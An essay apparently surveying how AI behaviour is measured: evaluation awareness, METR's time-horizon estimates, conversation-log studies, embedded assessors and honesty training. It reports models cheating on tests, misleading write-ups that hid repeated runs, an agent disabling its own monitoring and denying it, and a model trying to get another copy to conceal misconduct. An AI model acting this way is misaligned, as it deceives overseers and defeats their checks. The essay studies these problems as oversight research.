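*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Verbalized* awareness is the part that appears in the model's written reasoning. Companies usually measure it by having another AI system search the reasoning for remarks about being tested.

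Counting only the tests that a model mentions in its reasoning can badly undercount the tests it recognizes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that Anthropic published. When the institute asked models after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 12.5% of the tests and Claude Opus 4.6 detected 45.5%. But the share of cases in which the models mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model recognized fewer tests.

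A model can look safer just because it is better at recognizing tests. Suppose two models each misbehave in 10% of the cases they classify as ordinary use and 2% of the cases they classify as tests. If each model recognizes tests at one of the two rates above, and neither misclassifies ordinary use as a test, the results are as follows.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tests recognized | 12.5% | 45.5% |
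| Misbehavior in tests | 9.0% | 6.4% |
| Misbehavior in ordinary use | 10% | 10% |

The newer model appears to misbehave 29% less, but it behaves the same in ordinary use. The 10% and 2% figures are invented. A model that identifies a test when asked may not have noticed it while working.

Researchers disagree about how much AI models change their behavior when they recognize a test. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reports in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its joint work with OpenAI showed that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects models' behavior. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which changing models' internal awareness of tests shifted their safety-related behavior, though the size and direction of the shift varied between models. In another study they cite, adding or removing remarks about being tested in models' reasoning had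 at most small effects on the answers. Both results could be right, because removing a remark doesn't necessarily remove the recognition behind it.

Researchers have also looked inside models for signs that they recognize tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used a *linear probe*, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity. In all six models studied, the probe ranked a random test prompt above a random ordinary one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. But a probe may detect a difference in wording that has no effect on what the model does.

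To check such methods, Donnelly and colleagues trained the model Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognized a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. With no special instructions, the sign appeared in about 90% of answers to two sets of general-knowledge and truthfulness questions, but in about 1% or less of two sets of agent tasks. It also appeared in 8% of ordinary conversations. They then tried three kinds of methods for detecting recognition from the model's internal activity, and none was reliable.

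The agent tasks may therefore be better tests, since they resemble ordinary work. However, the sign could have missed some cases in which the model recognized a test. Before the extra training, the same model had said in 13.5% of its runs on one set of these tasks that someone might be evaluating it.

### When a better score is ambiguous

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, faced a related problem when it tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests or using forbidden methods. METR (2026) estimated 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to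 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable.

METR also saw the model reason about the test environment. METR found the visible cheating somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported similar faults, which suggests that OpenAI would notice worse ones. If later models show far fewer faults, METR could become more worried, since those models may have learned to avoid detection. A lower rate of misconduct is therefore reassuring only if researchers can still detect misconduct as well as before.

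Tests can also miss failures that have nothing to do with recognition. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model trained to work on long tasks. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in new ways that tests before deployment had missed, and OpenAI paused access. A model that keeps trying for hours has more chances to do something unwanted than in a short test.

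### Conversations as records

Conversation logs are the closest counterpart to voting registers and food receipts, because users start the conversations for their own purposes. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in February 2025. They used an AI model to remove the mainly factual ones, which left 308,210. They then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to label the values in Claude's replies and found 3,307 different ones. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%).

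A questionnaire would not have covered thousands of values, and the large sample also revealed rare, undesirable ones. The researchers traced some of these to conversations in which users might have bypassed Claude's safety training, and reported those conversations to the company's safety teams.

The labels describe what the replies expressed, and a reply that praises transparency can still leave out something important. Human reviewers judged that the labels matched the conversations 98.8% of the time, so the labels describe the text well, but they don't show that Claude was honest. The filter also removed more than half of the sample, including the factual conversations in which false statements would have been easiest to check. The data come from chats, so they reveal little about agents that edit files or send messages.

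Interpreting rates from such logs also requires knowing how many conversations called for the behavior. Claude strongly resisted the user in 3.0% of the conversations, usually by refusing a request or promoting opposing values. Assuming it never resisted without reason, that is three-quarters of the conversations where it should have resisted if those made up 4% of the total, but only a quarter if they made up 12%.

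### Published incidents

An incident report can establish that a model did something during real work. It can't show how often this happens, because it leaves out the jobs in which nothing went wrong. Even when the total is known, if one company finds 19 incidents in a million jobs and another finds 5, the first may have worse models or may monitor them better.

The list also omits anything the monitoring misses. A METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A charity's receipts can be incomplete too, but donors can seldom alter them, whereas agents may hide evidence. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, a model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal misconduct.

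### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors can examine evidence that companies don't publish, such as training records and models' behavior during internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the older practice of testing only the final version, shortly before release, is inadequate. Its reasons include that some of the worst failures could occur earlier and that models may recognize when they are being tested (evaluation awareness).

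On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Three of the arrangements show how much the terms differ. The details come partly from Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

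| Assessor | Access | Main limit on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can remove confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, on four agreed questions | What employees say stays private unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

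A developer's right to remove information from a report affects how far readers can trust it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that evidence was missing, but readers have to trust its judgment on much of the rest. By contrast, METR states in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it.

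NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports critics' view that the program fell short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September. One critic, Sydney Von Arx, said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Transluce also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's, but it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can at least see which questions the assessors could not answer.

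### Two accounts that did not match the record

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a case in which AI models gave misleading accounts of their work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips to invent a better way of training AI models. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human invention's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

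The models' write-ups made their work look better than it was. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If someone runs such a method ten times and reports the best result, that result will beat the average run by about 1.5 standard deviations. The transcripts show both models recognized that the repeats would inflate their scores, but Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both models also made their methods sound newer than they were.

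Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue, and that it is unclear how far the models were cheating, confused or incoherent. But someone who read only the write-ups would have overestimated the results, and the researchers found the problem by checking each submission. The models' written reasoning was useful evidence because it contained an admission, but reasoning without one is weaker evidence of honesty, since Claude Opus 4.6 seldom mentioned tests that it could identify when asked.

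The second case was a plain falsehood. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers two incidents that OpenAI had disclosed the day before. In one, an agent made a change that affected its own safety monitoring during a coding job, then told the user it had not. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-6 Astra and reports that OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. As with people, we can tell from the record that the account was false, but not why it was given.

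### Where the comparison with people holds

Three lessons from research on people also apply to tests of AI behavior. A model's description of its own behavior can be flattering, a narrow test can miss most of what matters, and a model that behaves well in one situation may not do so in another.

A model's self-report is a different kind of evidence from a person's. A professor who says that she answers 95% of her emails can think back to last week. When a model in a new conversation says how often it admits mistakes, it is usually not remembering anything, so its answer is closer to a prediction or a description of AI models in general. Lack of memory does little to excuse the false denial, though, because the agent was describing the job it had just done.

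A model's stated values are also a product of training. People learn what they ought to say from parents and teachers, but a developer can train a model directly on answers about honesty. That training may improve the model's conduct or only its answers. The two can change by different amounts, as in the earlier finding that instructing models to be agreeable changed their questionnaire answers much more than their behavior.

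The biggest advantage of studying models is that researchers can repeat the same test many times. If a model discloses a mistake in 60% of 1,000 runs of a task, the 95% confidence interval is about 57% to 63%. Researchers can also change one detail at a time. Donnelly and colleagues ran requests from one safety test with and without a statement that the interaction was an evaluation, and the share of answers with the section sign (§) rose from 5% to 94% when the statement was included. Comparing a model's conduct with and without the statement would show whether believing it is being evaluated affects how it behaves.

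Repeated testing can't rule out rare failures. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. If the model recognized all 3,000 as tests, that upper limit applies only to its behavior in tests. More repetitions would reduce random error but wouldn't remove an error common to all the tests.

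### Can models learn to report on themselves?

Some researchers think that training could make self-reports informative. In *Looking Inward*, Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behavior in imagined situations, such as whether they would choose a short-term or a long-term option. They also trained a second model to predict the first one's behavior, using examples of that behavior. The first model's predictions were more accurate, which suggests that it used information about itself that the second model lacked. However, this worked only on simple tasks.

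Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no such advantage in 21 models. Their models had no special training in describing themselves, so the two results don't contradict each other. But both studies concern small, easily checked facts about a model's output, and neither shows that a model can report whether it would deceive a user while working as an agent.

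Another approach trains honesty directly. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had a version of GPT-5 write a separate account, or confession, of how well it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, so admitting a fault did not lower the reward for the original answer. When the model had lied or left out a shortcoming in that answer, it often admitted this, and its confessions became modestly more honest with training.

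The main doubt is about who judges whether a model's confession is honest. Training can reward a model for admitting faults that the grader can detect, and the model may learn to admit only those. To test this, researchers would need faults that they know about but the training grader would have missed. The share of those faults that the model admits would show how far to trust its other confessions, much as checking membership lists showed how far to trust philosophers' reports about themselves.

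### Would wise reasoning predict conduct?

In *Imagining and Building Wise Machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems lack *metacognition*, the ability to monitor and manage their own thinking. They count intellectual humility, perspective-taking and adapting to context as parts of metacognition, and these overlap with the wise reasoning that psychologists measure in people. They expect systems with better metacognition to be safer and more cooperative, and to be better at handling unfamiliar situations and explaining themselves.

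This is a reasonable hypothesis about conduct, but a high score on a wisdom test wouldn't confirm it. A model can write "I may be wrong about this" because wise-sounding answers contain such sentences. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) use the term *facsimile problem* for the general difficulty that a model may produce the right moral answer by imitating moral reasoning without doing any.

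Tests that use only standard ethical cases can overrate AI models, and harder questions help reveal this. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with people. On the standard cases, which make the morally important facts obvious, the models generally reasoned better than people without training in philosophy. When the researchers hid those facts among irrelevant details, several of the models did significantly worse than people.

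A model might notice everything relevant and still not act on it. Epoch AI's two models recognized that their repeated runs would inflate the results, and ran them anyway. They would probably have earned credit on a test of moral or wise reasoning for seeing the problem.

Researchers could test whether wise reasoning predicts conduct by scoring many models on difficult cases, then giving them ordinary-looking office work in separate conversations. In some tasks, it would be unclear whether the model had permission to take a step. Other tasks would go badly, so that an honest report would disappoint the user. The researchers would count how often each model asked before acting and compare its final report with the log. They should also control for general ability, because more capable models may write wiser answers and finish more of the work, leaving fewer failures to report.
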